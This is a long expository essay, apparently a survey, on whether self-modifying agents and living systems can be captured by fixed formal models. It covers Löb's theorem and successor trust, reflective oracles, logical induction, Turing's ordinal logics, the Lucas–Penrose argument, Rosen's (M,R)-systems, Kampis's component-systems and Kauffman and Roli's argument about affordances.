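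The drawback is that the agent can trust its successor only about statements of a certain form, which excludes "The button will be pressed at some time." But Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of total reward can often be put into this form if later rewards count for less and the weights have a finite sum. At any time, the agent then knows a limit on how much reward is still to come, and this limit shrinks towards zero. The agent can therefore compare finite sums plus this limit.

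### Probabilities instead of proofs

Another approach is to give up certainty. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, constructed a probability assignment that can describe itself to any finite precision. If the probability of a statement lies strictly between 0.3 and 0.4, the system is certain that it does. It can't be certain of the exact value, and this slight imprecision avoids the contradiction. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that the system is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as systems based on proofs.

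Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced in 2015, apply a similar idea to programs that toss coins. In the version in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), a program may ask the oracle whether a given program, on a given input, will produce a given output with probability greater than $p$. The program it asks about may also consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

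Suppose the earlier agent, which looks up its own forecast and does the opposite, asks an oracle whether it will order screws with a probability above one half. It waits if the answer is yes and orders if the answer is no. An oracle that always said yes or always said no would be wrong. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the agent orders with a probability of exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to toss a coin. The contrary agent therefore has a fixed point when forecasts are probabilities, although it had none when they were limited to 0 or 1.

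If a program might never halt, the oracle assigns the probability of its not halting to some output, so it can answer every question without revealing which programs halt.

Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of game strategies. The class contains every computable strategy and the best responses of players who are uncertain which of its strategies the others are using. An agent can therefore have accurate beliefs about a world containing agents as capable as itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that a similar oracle exists for agents whose model of the universe includes themselves and the predictor they use.

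No program can be a reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle on the right values, but it can't detect when they have settled. A reflective oracle also only makes predictions consistent, and doesn't assess whether the predicted behaviour is good.

### Logical induction

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an algorithm, which an ordinary computer could in principle run, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily while a separate process slowly proves theorems. They treat each probability as a market price. If "this program outputs 7" has a probability of 40%, traders can buy or sell a share for 40 cents that is worth a dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy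 and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits.

Suppose that every day there is a new sentence that reads "today the algorithm gives this sentence a probability below 80%". A confident answer, whether yes or no, would make itself wrong. The algorithm's probabilities for these sentences converge to 80%, and no efficient trader can tell whether the next probability will be slightly above or below that.

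The algorithm also learns to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later consider a statement more than 95% likely, it now considers that statement at least 95% likely. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the trust is approximate and doesn't extend to paradoxical sentences.

The algorithm treats its axioms in a similar way. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the algorithm becomes nearly certain by day $n$ that no proof of up to $f(n)$ symbols reaches a contradiction. But its probability that no proof of any length reaches one never approaches 1. The agent therefore has the confidence it needs over any period in which it could act.

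Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. It also doesn't make decisions, so trusting its future beliefs isn't the same as approving a successor's actions.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a less formal kind of reasoning might also avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. It describes an estimator that changes its estimates in response to heuristic arguments. If such an estimator trusted itself, learning that a good argument for a large value exists would raise its estimate even before it saw the argument. The paper presents this as plausible but says that investigating it further would require a clearer picture of how the estimator would work.

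### A universe with finitely many states

Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, thinks the whole difficulty comes from unnecessary infinities. According to current physics, our universe can contain at most about $10^{120}$ bits of information. A finite universe has finitely many possible states, agents and histories, so a statement about all of them can be replaced by a very long list of statements about particular cases, and a procedure can decide each one. The resulting theory is consistent and complete and doesn't need the general theory of whole numbers, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

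This is right in principle, but the agent has to fit inside the universe it reasons about. A universe of $10^{120}$ bits has $2^{10^{120}}$ possible states, too many for any agent to check one at a time. The agent would need short general arguments, and the obvious source of these is the arithmetic Hibbard wants to avoid. Hibbard thinks that inaccurate models and limited memory and speed are more serious problems for real agents than Löb's theorem.

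His own agent judges self-improvements by experience. It records its past performance and learns a model that predicts its future success, including how that success depends on its computing resources. For example, if a chess program's rating has risen with search depth, one can use that trend to estimate how well it would play with a deeper search. The agent doesn't need to work out what its improved version will do, but it also has no proof that the pattern will continue.

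### Successor trust since 2025

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask when an agent would want to change its later self, whether or not it can prove anything about that later self. In their sense, an earlier agent trusts a later one if it doesn't prefer to modify it. They build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

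Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about one's situation. In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. They assume that only outward behaviour affects the agent's utility. It follows easily that the agent never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself, since the same behaviour without the modification is just as good. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision, so no agent has to trust another.

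The other version chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, erases its memory, and asks it again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 dollars for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it also presses red, so it might benefit from rewriting itself. To prove that the agent doesn't want to modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then try more detailed ones.

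They describe all these results as mathematical sketches. The theorems' conclusion is that an agent has no reason to change its way of deciding, whereas the Gödel machine needs the conclusion that a particular new program is better.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives up full certification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. It argues that the Löbian obstacle then limits self-improvement but does not prevent it. This is reasonable, but a successor that is probably good for a million steps may not be good afterwards. The time-limited scores in Moser and colleagues' gates had the same weakness.

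### An agent that keeps adding axioms

So far, the agent has tried to justify a successor from its present axioms. It could instead change the axioms. Suppose that every Sunday the shop agent adds the statement "the axioms I have used until now are consistent". It can then prove something it couldn't before.

Turing studied such sequences in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). The first theory, $T_0$, is a theory of arithmetic. $T_1$ is $T_0$ plus the axiom "$T_0$ is consistent", and each later finite stage adds the consistency of the one before it. The axioms of all the finite stages together form a theory $T_\omega$, adding the consistency of $T_\omega$ gives $T_{\omega+1}$, and so on. The subscripts are ordinals, which continue counting beyond the whole numbers.

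A program that lists the axioms of one theory can be turned mechanically into a program that lists the axioms of the next. Reaching $T_\omega$ requires a program that lists all the earlier stages, and this program serves as the label for $\omega$. Many different programs can do this, and the choice of program affects what the next theory can prove.

Turing found that this choice can hide the answer to a mathematical question. Take any true statement that every number has some property a computer can check. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. Turing proved that for a suitable choice of label, $T_{\omega+1}$ proves the statement. One way to do this is with a program that lists $T_0, T_1, T_2$ and so on, while checking one number after another. If it ever finds an exception, it lists $T_{\omega+1}$ itself as the next stage. (It can refer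 to this later theory by Kleene's theorem.)

If the statement is true, the program never finds an exception, and the label is a proper one for $\omega$. We can prove in $T_{\omega+1}$ that there is no exception. If there were one, $T_\omega$ would contain $T_{\omega+1}$, including the axiom that $T_\omega$ is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, $T_\omega$ would then be inconsistent, which contradicts that axiom of $T_{\omega+1}$.

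The proof is short, and we learn nothing new from it, because we can't know that the label is proper unless we already know that the statement is true. No program can pick out all the proper labels. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that a stronger kind of step reaches every truth of arithmetic. Each step adds the principle that if the theory proves $A(n)$ for each number $n$, then $A(n)$ is true for all $n$, which is the inference Weaver's machine couldn't make. But this also depends on choosing the right labels, and no program can do that, because it could then list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's first theorem rules out.

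The shop agent's weekly additions therefore don't take it beyond a fixed description. A single program generates all of them, and everything the agent will ever prove is a theorem of one theory, $T_\omega$. If the agent uses another program to choose labels beyond $\omega$, a larger fixed program still lists all its theorems. To go beyond every such program, the agent would have to get its labels from an uncomputable source, such as an oracle, an idea Turing introduced in this same work.

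The agent also can't prove that its additions are safe. If it reasons in a consistent theory $T$ and wants to add the axiom "$T$ is consistent", it can't first prove in $T$ that the extended theory is consistent, since that would also prove that $T$ is consistent.

### The Lucas–Penrose argument

Some philosophers have concluded from Gödel's theorems that no formal system can capture a human mind. John Lucas argued in 1961 that no consistent machine capable of arithmetic is a complete model of the mind, because there is always a sentence that the machine can't prove but that we can see to be true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), and concluded that the brain must use some uncomputable physical process.

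Gödel's sentence is true if the machine's formal system $F$ is consistent. Hilary Putnam had already replied in 1960 that we can prove only this conditional, and $F$ can prove it too. To conclude that the sentence is true, we need to know that $F$ is consistent. We may be confident of this for a simple system such as ordinary arithmetic, but we might have no idea for one complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician would accept.

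In a later version, Penrose tries to supply the missing knowledge. Suppose $F$ captures all the mathematical reasoning I consider beyond doubt, and I know this. I also know such reasoning is sound, so $F$ must be sound and therefore consistent. But then I can be certain of a sentence that $F$ can't prove, so $F$ doesn't capture all my reasoning.

David Chalmers replied in 1995 that Penrose's argument wrongly assumes we can know that our own reasoning is sound. Anyone, machine or not, who reasons well enough about their own beliefs and is certain that their reasoning is sound can derive a contradiction. The same self-trust makes the procrastinating agent inconsistent. Without that assumption, Penrose's argument doesn't rule out that we are machines. Paul Benacerraf had suggested in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to find out which ones.

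Human mathematicians come to trust their axioms mostly through long experience and some understanding of what the axioms are about. An agent could do something similar, as a logical inductor does when it becomes confident that its axioms won't soon lead to a contradiction. Neither the mathematicians' confidence nor the agent's is a proof of consistency.

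## The view that self-producing organisation lies beyond computation

Penrose looked for something uncomputable in the physics of the brain, while the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen looked for it in the organisation of every living thing, down to a single cell. A cell replaces its parts as they wear out, including the parts that do the replacing. In *Life Itself* (1991), Rosen argued that no machine can do this and that no computable model can fully represent it.

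Rosen followed a motto of his teacher Nicolas Rashevsky, "throw away the physics, keep the organisation". He treated the parts of an organism as black boxes and studied only how they act on one another. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (Siekmann, 2017) gives an example of why this can be useful. Many kinds of cell send signals through rising and falling calcium levels, using much the same channels and pumps. The signals still differ greatly between kinds of cell, because the channels and pumps interact differently.

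### Two kinds of cause

Rosen took from Aristotle the idea that the question "why?" can have several kinds of answer. Suppose a process $f$ turns $a$ into $b$:

$$b=f(a).$$

One explanation for why there is a $b$ is $a$, the material that went in, which is called the *material cause*. Another is $f$, the thing that transformed it, which is called the *efficient cause*. When an enzyme turns one chemical into another, the first chemical is the material cause and the enzyme is the efficient cause. The enzyme comes out of the reaction unchanged.

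Rosen counted software as material and hardware as the efficient cause, since a file does nothing until a computer runs it. On his account, all three of the shop agent's files are material, and the computer makes the new policy file, even though it is natural to say that the updater file does.

### A system that makes its own makers

Enzymes degrade, so a cell needs something to replace them. Whatever replaces them also degrades and needs a replacement, and so on. To stop this regress, Rosen proposed the *metabolism–repair system*, or (M,R)-system, in 1958. In its simplest form it has three equations:

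$$B=f(A),\qquad f=\Phi(B),\qquad \Phi=B(f).$$

| Equation | Material | Maker | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B=f(A)$ | Food, $A$ | Metabolism, $f$ | The enzymes turn food into products. |
| $f=\Phi(B)$ | Products, $B$ | Repair, $\Phi$ | The repair process makes new enzymes from the products. |
| $\Phi=B(f)$ | Metabolism, $f$ | Products, $B$ | The products renew the repair process, with the enzymes as material. |

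The last equation looks odd because $B$, which was material before, is now a maker. Rosen reasoned roughly that if $\Phi$ is the only possible repair process that makes $f$ from a product $b$, then $b$ and $f$ together determine $\Phi$. So $b$ can serve as a function that takes $f$ and returns $\Phi$.

Metabolism makes the products, the products make repair, and repair makes metabolism. These dependencies form a circle within the system, so it doesn't need an endless series of repairers, and only the food comes from outside.

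Rosen called such a system *closed to efficient causation*, and he held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way. Siekmann objects that, contrary to Rosen's suggestion, this closure doesn't follow from the design of (M,R)-systems, and recommends treating it as a hypothesis to test on real organisms. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) write in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* that few people dispute that organisms generate the catalysts they need, and that the controversy is about what this implies for computation.

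The shop agent is not closed to efficient causation. Its updater can rewrite every file, including its own, but none of the files makes the computer that runs them.

### Models and simulations

Rosen thought that science works by matching causes in the world with implications in a formal system. A formal system is a *model* of something if the implications between its statements have the same pattern as the causal relations between the events. This is a strict form of capture by structure, whereas a *simulation* only has to give the right results.

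Siekmann uses two papers by Turing to illustrate the difference between a simulation and a model. A machine can pass Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence by simulation, because it only has to convince a human judge in conversation that it is human, however it produces its answers. In 1952 Turing proposed a model of how patterns form in a developing embryo, which represents their cause as two interacting chemicals that spread at different speeds.

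Rosen held that a simulation also turns the parts of the original system that make things into material to be worked on. When a universal Turing machine imitates another machine, the other machine is only symbols on the tape, and the universal machine's own hardware carries out every step. Rosen concluded that "one can learn nothing about entailment by looking at a simulation", where "entailment" means what brings about what.

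Wells (2006), in *In defense of mechanism*, replies that engineers simulate the flow of air over a wing to find out what causes what. This is a good objection to Rosen's sentence as worded. But engineers learn about the causes the program represents, which differ from those that drive the computer, so Rosen's distinction between the two still holds.

### Why Rosen thought no machine could close the loop

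Rosen called a model *simulable* if a Turing machine can run it. A *mechanism* is a natural system whose models are all simulable. Wells breaks Rosen's argument into 18 propositions, which reduce to these steps:

1. A mechanism has a single largest model, which contains everything one can know about it and has a finite program.
2. A mechanism also has a finite set of smallest models, and the largest model is simply these smallest ones put together. One can therefore separate a mechanism's parts, describe each alone, and recover the whole by combining the descriptions.
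3. In a machine, makers and materials are separate too. Hardware changes software, but software never makes hardware. Only another piece of hardware can do that.
4. Suppose one piece of hardware has no maker inside the system. Adding a maker for it means adding more hardware, which then has no maker itself.
5. Repeating this forever would take infinitely many parts, but the largest model is finite.
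6. The existing parts can't take on the extra work either. They would have to divide into smaller and smaller parts without end, but the set of smallest models is finite.
7. Therefore no mechanism contains a closed loop of makers. Organisms do contain one, so they are not mechanisms, and at least one model of an organism is not simulable.

The argument depends heavily on whether the parts can be separated. A watchmaker can take the gears out of a watch, study them one at a time and put them back. In an (M,R)-system, $B$ is a material in one equation and a maker in another, so we cannot separate the makers from the materials. If we take out the repair process to study it alone, the enzymes it was replacing soon disappear.

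Critics reject several of these steps. Wells, for instance, argues that software can affect hardware and that pieces of hardware can act on one another in loops.

Even if the argument works, it may still be possible to simulate some of what happens in an organism. Rosen accepted that each process, taken alone, could be a mechanism. But in a passage that Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009) quote, he denied that any collection of separate models "could be pasted together to capture the organism itself". Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, describe his conclusion more strongly, as the claim that living systems cannot exist in a computational universe.

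Even if Rosen was right about organisms, his theory supports the view that a fixed model can capture an ordinary self-modifying AI agent. In *Drawing the Boundary Between Subject and Object*, he wrote that systems without closed causal loops are, broadly, what he meant by machines or mechanisms. The shop agent has no such loop, so it is a mechanism however often it rewrites its files, and all its models are simulable.

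### Loops in mathematics

Rosen thought that formal mathematics excludes loops in the same way machines do. A definition is *impredicative* if it defines something by referring to a collection that contains that thing. For example, the least upper bound of a set of numbers is defined as the smallest of the set's upper bounds, which include the least upper bound itself. In a fully formalised system, by contrast, everything comes from a few starting elements by fixed rules, one step at a time. Rosen concluded that nothing in such a system can help produce what came before it, so the system cannot contain a closed loop.

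Rosen cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem as evidence that self-referential statements fall outside any formalisation of arithmetic. This is mistaken, because Gödel's sentence can be written in the formal system, even though it can't be proved there. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that programs can also refer to themselves, although they run one step at a time. Self-reference isn't enough to put a system beyond computation, so Rosen's case has to rest on his argument about makers.

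A common objection to Rosen was that a living body consists of finitely many mechanical particles, so one could in principle rebuild it particle by particle. Rosen replied mainly that the assembly would then not be mechanical, but he didn't explain why putting mechanical particles together should require a non-mechanical process.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine also looks like a counterexample. Rosen dismissed it as a confusion of hardware with software, but Wells disagrees. The machine still differs from a cell, because nothing in its design replaces its own builder when that part wears out.

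### Other kinds of closure

Several other theories define living systems by some kind of closed loop. *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of these theories.

- **Autopoiesis**, which means "self-production", is Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela's name for a network of processes that continually produces the components that carry out those processes. Their related idea of *operational closure* defines a system by operations that depend on one another in a closed network, while matter and energy still pass in and out.
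- **Semantic closure**, Howard Pattee's term, is a loop between symbols and physical processes. The symbols in DNA direct the production of the molecules that read DNA.
- **Closure of constraints**, from Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, defines an organism by the things that channel its processes without being used up, as enzymes do. Each of these constraints depends on others and helps to maintain others.

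Feedback alone isn't enough for closure in these senses. Estrada (2018), in *Conscious Enactive Computation*, gives the example of a thermostat and a house, which together control the temperature although neither builds the other. Estrada nevertheless thinks that a more basic kind of closure, a series of changes that returns a system to an earlier state, applies equally to computers and organisms. But this standard is too weak, because by Estrada's own account water meets it by freezing and thawing again, and water doesn't make any of the things that freeze or thaw it.

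These theories also differ over computation. Rubin and colleagues distinguish three claims that people make when they call life "non-computable":

- No algorithm can generate the system's behaviour.
- No finite formal system can describe it completely.
- Computation doesn't explain it, even if a simulation predicts it correctly.

They associate Rosen mainly with the first two claims, and Maturana and Varela with the last. Only the claim about generating behaviour would rule out capture by generation. Someone could agree with Maturana and Varela that a simulated cell isn't alive and still use the simulation to predict everything a real cell does.

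### Jaeger's argument that AI systems are not agents

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, uses these ideas to argue that AI "agents" are not really agents. In Jaeger's sense, an agent acts on its own behalf and sets its own goals. An organism's most basic goal is to stay alive, and it has this goal because it continually makes itself. An algorithm, by contrast, depends on people for its instructions, its objective and the computer it runs on, so it always acts on behalf of somebody else. Jaeger applies this even to large language models, whose task of continuing text is very general but still comes from their developers.

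Jaeger also compares the design of computers with that of cells. Engineers separate hardware from software so that one computer can run any program. In a cell, DNA guides the production of the enzymes that read and copy it. If DNA is like the tape of a Turing machine, the tape helps to make the head that reads it. The enzymes must also fold into the right shape, which they do only under suitable conditions. The cell maintains those conditions with membranes and transport proteins that it makes itself.

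Jaeger accepts that a program can imitate this kind of organisation. For example, Mossio and colleagues represented closure using a system in which operations rewrite the program's own rules. But Jaeger points out that current AI systems don't work this way, and expects any simulation of an organism to be incomplete, partly for Rosen's reasons.

For ordinary software, Jaeger agrees that one fixed interpreter describes every self-rewriting program. An algorithm can surprise us, but Jaeger says its instructions and computational environment remain "predefined and fixed". This is true of the shop agent's interpreter but not of its three files.

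It is less clear why the source of a goal should matter so much. If the shop agent rewrites its objective, Jaeger can reply that the owner wrote the updater that made the change. But an organism's drive to survive also came from outside the individual, through the evolution of its ancestors. The real difference must then be that an organism maintains the body that pursues its goals, but this doesn't limit how well a program can order screws. Jaeger also lists common sense and coping with ambiguity among the abilities algorithms lack, but language models now show both in everyday use.

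### A critique of machine consciousness

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, use Rosen's work to argue that running the right program could never be enough to make an AI conscious. They first argue that what a device computes depends on how somebody interprets it. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts if both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. It computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", but "or" if 0 volts means "true". They think that consciousness can't depend on a choice of interpretation, and depends instead on how an organism maintains itself.

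Bishop and Nasuto think living tissue isn't enough either. Nasuto and colleagues connected a mobile robot to a culture of rat brain cells, which received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back to its motors. They saw no evidence of independent agency. Bishop and Nasuto attribute this to the cells lacking the organisation of a whole, self-maintaining body.

Bishop and Nasuto reject the reply that self-maintenance is just another mechanism, which engineers could copy once they understood it. They cite Rosen's former student Aloisius Louie, who reworked Rosen's proofs with more rigorous mathematics. According to Louie, a system cannot be partly closed to efficient causation. Bishop and Nasuto infer that adding mechanical parts one at a time can never produce a closed system.

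This doesn't follow. A ring road is also either complete or incomplete, and building the last stretch completes it. Likewise, a system with metabolism and repair but nothing to renew the repair process is not closed, and adding something that renews it would close the system. To show that a machine could never gain this last part, Bishop and Nasuto need Rosen's claim that makers and materials always stay separate in a machine. Critics reject that claim, and Louie's all-or-nothing result doesn't establish it.

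They have a better argument against inferring that an organism is a mechanism from the fact that all its parts are. Flat maps can cover every region of the Earth, but the Earth isn't flat. A complete set of mechanistic descriptions of a cell's parts might similarly leave out something about how the whole cell works. The analogy shows that the inference is unsafe, but not that organisms are beyond computation.

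Bishop and Nasuto think a non-biological system could be conscious if it maintained itself in the right way. It wouldn't be enough for an AI to predict the future and act on its predictions, since people would still have to build and maintain the machinery that makes them.

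## The view that new components and new uses cannot be listed in advance

Rosen's argument was about what makes the parts of an organism. George Kampis, who studied evolution and cognition in Budapest and Tübingen, instead criticized fixed descriptions for having a fixed list of variables. Evolution keeps producing new things that change the conditions for whatever evolves next, and a model written beforehand may have no variables for them. The shop agent raises the same problem on a small scale when it adds the weather forecast to its policy.

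Kampis set out his theory in the 1991 book *Self-Modifying Systems in Biology and Cognitive Science*. In a review of the book, Joslyn (1996) explains that the theory treats observations as pairs of names and values, such as "boxes on the shelf" and 20. Only the values change in an ordinary model of a changing system, but in the systems that interested Kampis, the names change too.

### Partial and complete self-modification

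*Computability, Self-Reference, and Self-Amendment* (Kampis, 1995) begins by distinguishing partial from complete self-reference. The sentence "this sentence is false" refers to itself only partially, because a reader must already know what "sentence" and "false" mean. In complete self-reference, every term gets its meaning from inside the system. English is like this to a Martian who knows no human language, because every explanation of an English word consists of more English words. Kampis concludes that complete self-reference is possible but that nobody outside the system can understand it.

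Kampis divides self-modification in the same way. It is partial if something stays fixed throughout, as an interpreter does while a program rewrites its own text. He thinks all self-modification in software is partial, because something fixed, even if only the processor chip, has to run the program. He therefore agrees that a fixed interpreter describes every self-rewriting program, but he doubts whether everything in nature has such a fixed level.

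### A game of changing the rules

Kampis uses Nomic, a game from the philosopher Peter Suber's book *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), to illustrate the problem. A move in Nomic is a proposal to change one of the rules, and the players vote on it. The rules also determine how many votes a change needs, so the players can change that too. The game starts with 29 rules, some harder to change than others, but the players can abolish this distinction as well. They could turn Nomic into Monopoly by adding rules for the board, dice and cards, and then repealing every rule about changing rules.

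Paradoxes arise easily. Suppose chamber A decides that chamber B must now decide by 6 votes to 3 instead of 5 to 4. The change needs B's approval, and B rejects it by 5 to 4. The rejection is valid only if the 5-to-4 rule still applies. Human players can argue about whether it does, but a program needs a definite order of events. The shop agent has one, because an edit to the updater takes effect only after the agent has saved it.

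In Nomic, the players change the rules. Kampis asks whether the rules could instead change themselves, with a starting set that determines every later change even after all the original rules are gone. More generally, Kampis asks whether every self-modifying process is equivalent to one with fixed rules.

Lu's simulation theorem shows that a fixed formal model can fully capture self-modifying software. A fixed program could also run a game of Nomic if the players wrote their rules in a programming language, but it would need their votes as inputs. Kampis was looking for natural systems that change their own rules without players or a fixed interpreter.

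### Component-systems

Kampis called such systems component-systems. Goertzel, in *Chaotic Logic* (1994), quotes the book's definition, which has three conditions:

1. There is a finite set of permanent building blocks that nothing can divide.
2. These blocks can form an open-ended variety of components, according to some rule of composition.
3. The system's own processes assemble the components and take them apart, and every component that the rule allows can actually occur.

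Kampis suggests imagining LEGO structures that build other LEGO structures. His main example from nature is a soup of organic molecules that react to form new molecules. He compares the molecules to Nomic rules that carry themselves out.

According to his "main theorem", nobody can know the names of the components, or what those names mean, before the system produces them. He concludes that the behaviour of a component-system is "fully uncomputable and unpredictable".

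This claim isn't a theorem in the sense that Rice's and Löb's are. Goertzel complains that the book never adequately defines a component-system formally, which makes the claim hard to test. He also argues that a computer subject to random errors could meet all three conditions. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the conditions as stated. Given the bricks and the rule for joining them, a program can work through an endless numbered list of every possible LEGO structure, starting with the smallest, so each structure's number is determined before anyone builds it.

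Kampis anticipated this objection and called such lists "universal libraries", such as the set of all possible genomes. Joslyn reports two replies. The first is that describing a component takes about as much information as making it, and this amount grows exponentially with the number and size of the components, so the library soon becomes useless. The second is that the library leaves out some of what the components can do, since "every action, physical or logical, brings forward new potentialities as a side product."

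The reply about information concerns whether such models are practical. Joslyn, who largely agrees with Kampis, thinks Kampis should have admitted that they are possible in principle and argued only that they are far too big to build. Joslyn says we learn nothing by imagining a computer the size of the solar system. His advice is sensible, but following it means giving up the claim that component-systems are uncomputable in Turing's sense. To keep that claim, Kampis needs the other reply, that a list of structures doesn't determine what the structures do.

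### Shifting reading frames

Kampis's main example is the virus φX174. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so it matters where they start. Starting from the first letter of ATGCATTGG gives ATG, CAT and TGG, while starting from the second gives TGC and ATT, with two letters left over. Some stretches of the virus's DNA code for two different proteins, depending on where reading starts. In Kampis's account, chemical conditions in the infected cell determine which protein it makes, so the process controls how one of its own molecules is read.

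Kampis uses the term "reading frame" for the way a system takes information from a component. In a Turing machine, the reading frame is the convention that connects the marks on the tape with the symbols the head recognises. It is part of the machine's design, and nothing on the tape can change it. In a cell, a new molecule may change how the cell reads an old one, which can lead to further new molecules that may change the reading again. Kampis concludes that we can never know how many ways there are to express a given piece of genetic material.

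Kampis argues that a cell's set of reading frames is unbounded, because one more reaction could always add another. A machine built with many frames would always have a bounded set, he says, even if someone added a frame whenever the cell used one that the machine lacked.

But a fixed program can handle an unbounded number of cases. The shop agent's interpreter can run any finite text, including other interpreters, each with its own way of reading data. The virus is an easy case, since a program that translates DNA into proteins can take the starting position as an extra input.

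To rule out a fixed program, Kampis needs the stronger premise that no finite rule determines what each component will do in every new context. He doesn't prove this premise, but introduces it with the words "If we can agree that such a contextual element is never finitely definable". For molecules, the laws of physics may well be such a rule. This is compatible with Joslyn's account of Kampis, in which a complex system always does the same thing, even though nobody can predict what that is before seeing it happen once.

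### A definition that grows with the system

Kampis proposes that we define a component-system only as it unfolds. The usual method starts with a phrase like "let $X$ be the set of states", which completes the definition before anything happens. Kampis has called this "definition by intimidation". He would instead describe the state at time $t$, then the state at time $t+1$, and combine these into one set at the end. The idea comes from constructive mathematics, whose leading figure, L. E. J. Brouwer, objected to treating an infinite set as if all its members were already there.

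For the shop agent, the definition would begin with variables such as the threshold and the order size. It would gain a variable for the weather forecast in the week the agent first used a forecast. The list of variables would not be complete at any point while the agent was running.

Kampis calls such a definition non-algorithmic because, he says, designing an algorithm is not itself an algorithm, and here the designing continues while the system runs. But a process can unfold one step at a time and still follow a fixed rule. We never have a complete list of the digits of π, for example, but a short program produces each one in turn. Co-algebra, which Abramsky and colleagues recommend for modelling self-referential systems, also describes a system by its next step. A growing definition therefore rules out a fixed description only if no fixed rule determines how it grows, and Kampis gives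 no independent argument that there is no such rule.

### The uses of a screwdriver

Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, make a related argument about uses instead of components. They start from *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an animal. They define an affordance as a possible use of $X$ to do $Y$. New uses play a large part in evolution. Feathers, for instance, kept animals warm before helping them fly. The swim bladder probably evolved from the lungs of lungfish, after water got into a lung and the mixture of air and water let the fish sense its buoyancy.

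Kauffman and Roli contrast evolution with a billiard table. The edges of the table fix all the possible positions of the balls before anyone plays a shot, and the laws of motion then determine where the balls go. In evolution, the relevant variables change. For example, an elephant's ability to shower itself with its trunk affects its survival, but this wasn't a relevant variable before there were elephants.

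They also point out that the universe will never produce most of the things it could. There are about $10^{260}$ possible proteins with 200 amino acids. They calculate that making each one once would take $10^{37}$ times the age of the universe, even if all $10^{80}$ particles each made a new protein every $10^{-43}$ seconds. (Their figures actually imply about $10^{120}$ times.) The phrase "all chains of 200 amino acids" still covers every one of these proteins, but it is much harder to specify what they can be used for.

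The same is true of a screwdriver. People can use it to turn screws, open paint, wedge a door or, with a stick, spear fish. They could rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. Nobody in 1265 could have used a screwdriver to short-circuit a wire, and we don't know what people will do with one in a thousand years. Kauffman and Roli's argument has four premises:

1. The number of uses is indefinite. It isn't a particular number, and we have no way of knowing whether it is infinite.
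2. The uses have no natural order.
3. We can't deduce one use from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, but this doesn't tell us that its corners can crack coconuts.
4. Two sets are identical only if they have the same members, so we can't apply set theory to an object's uses without being able to establish what they all are.

They conclude that no mathematics based on set theory, including arithmetic and differential equations, can model how new uses arise, though they accept that such mathematics can model existing organisms. *A third transition in science?* repeats the argument but calls it "not a mathematical proof but a conceptual demonstration".

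The first premise is reasonable as a description of what we know, but the fourth is wrong. The axiom that sets with the same members are identical doesn't require anyone to know the members. For example, the programs that never halt form a well-defined set, although no program can list them all. A set doesn't need a natural order either. The third premise is true but doesn't help the argument much. To work out whether an engine block can crack a coconut, we would start from the block's hardness and shape, not from its use as a paperweight.

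*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) applies set theory to affordances, which it treats as relations between actors, objects and environments. It handles unclear cases with rough sets, which separate what definitely belongs to a set from what only possibly does. This works once someone has specified the actors, objects and properties, but it doesn't provide a way to name properties that nobody has thought of yet, which is the harder part of Kauffman and Roli's problem.

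Kauffman and Roli consider the objection that a detailed enough description of the universe would include every new use. They reply that in biology we must explain parts by what they do for the whole. Hearts exist because they keep animals alive, and a description of particles would leave this out. But we can still derive what happens from a description that doesn't explain why it happens.

They also discuss Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows all the forces and positions in nature and can calculate the entire future. They answer that they are "clearly referring to human impossibility", so their conclusion is about what people can list and predict. It leaves open whether a fixed law generates everything that happens.

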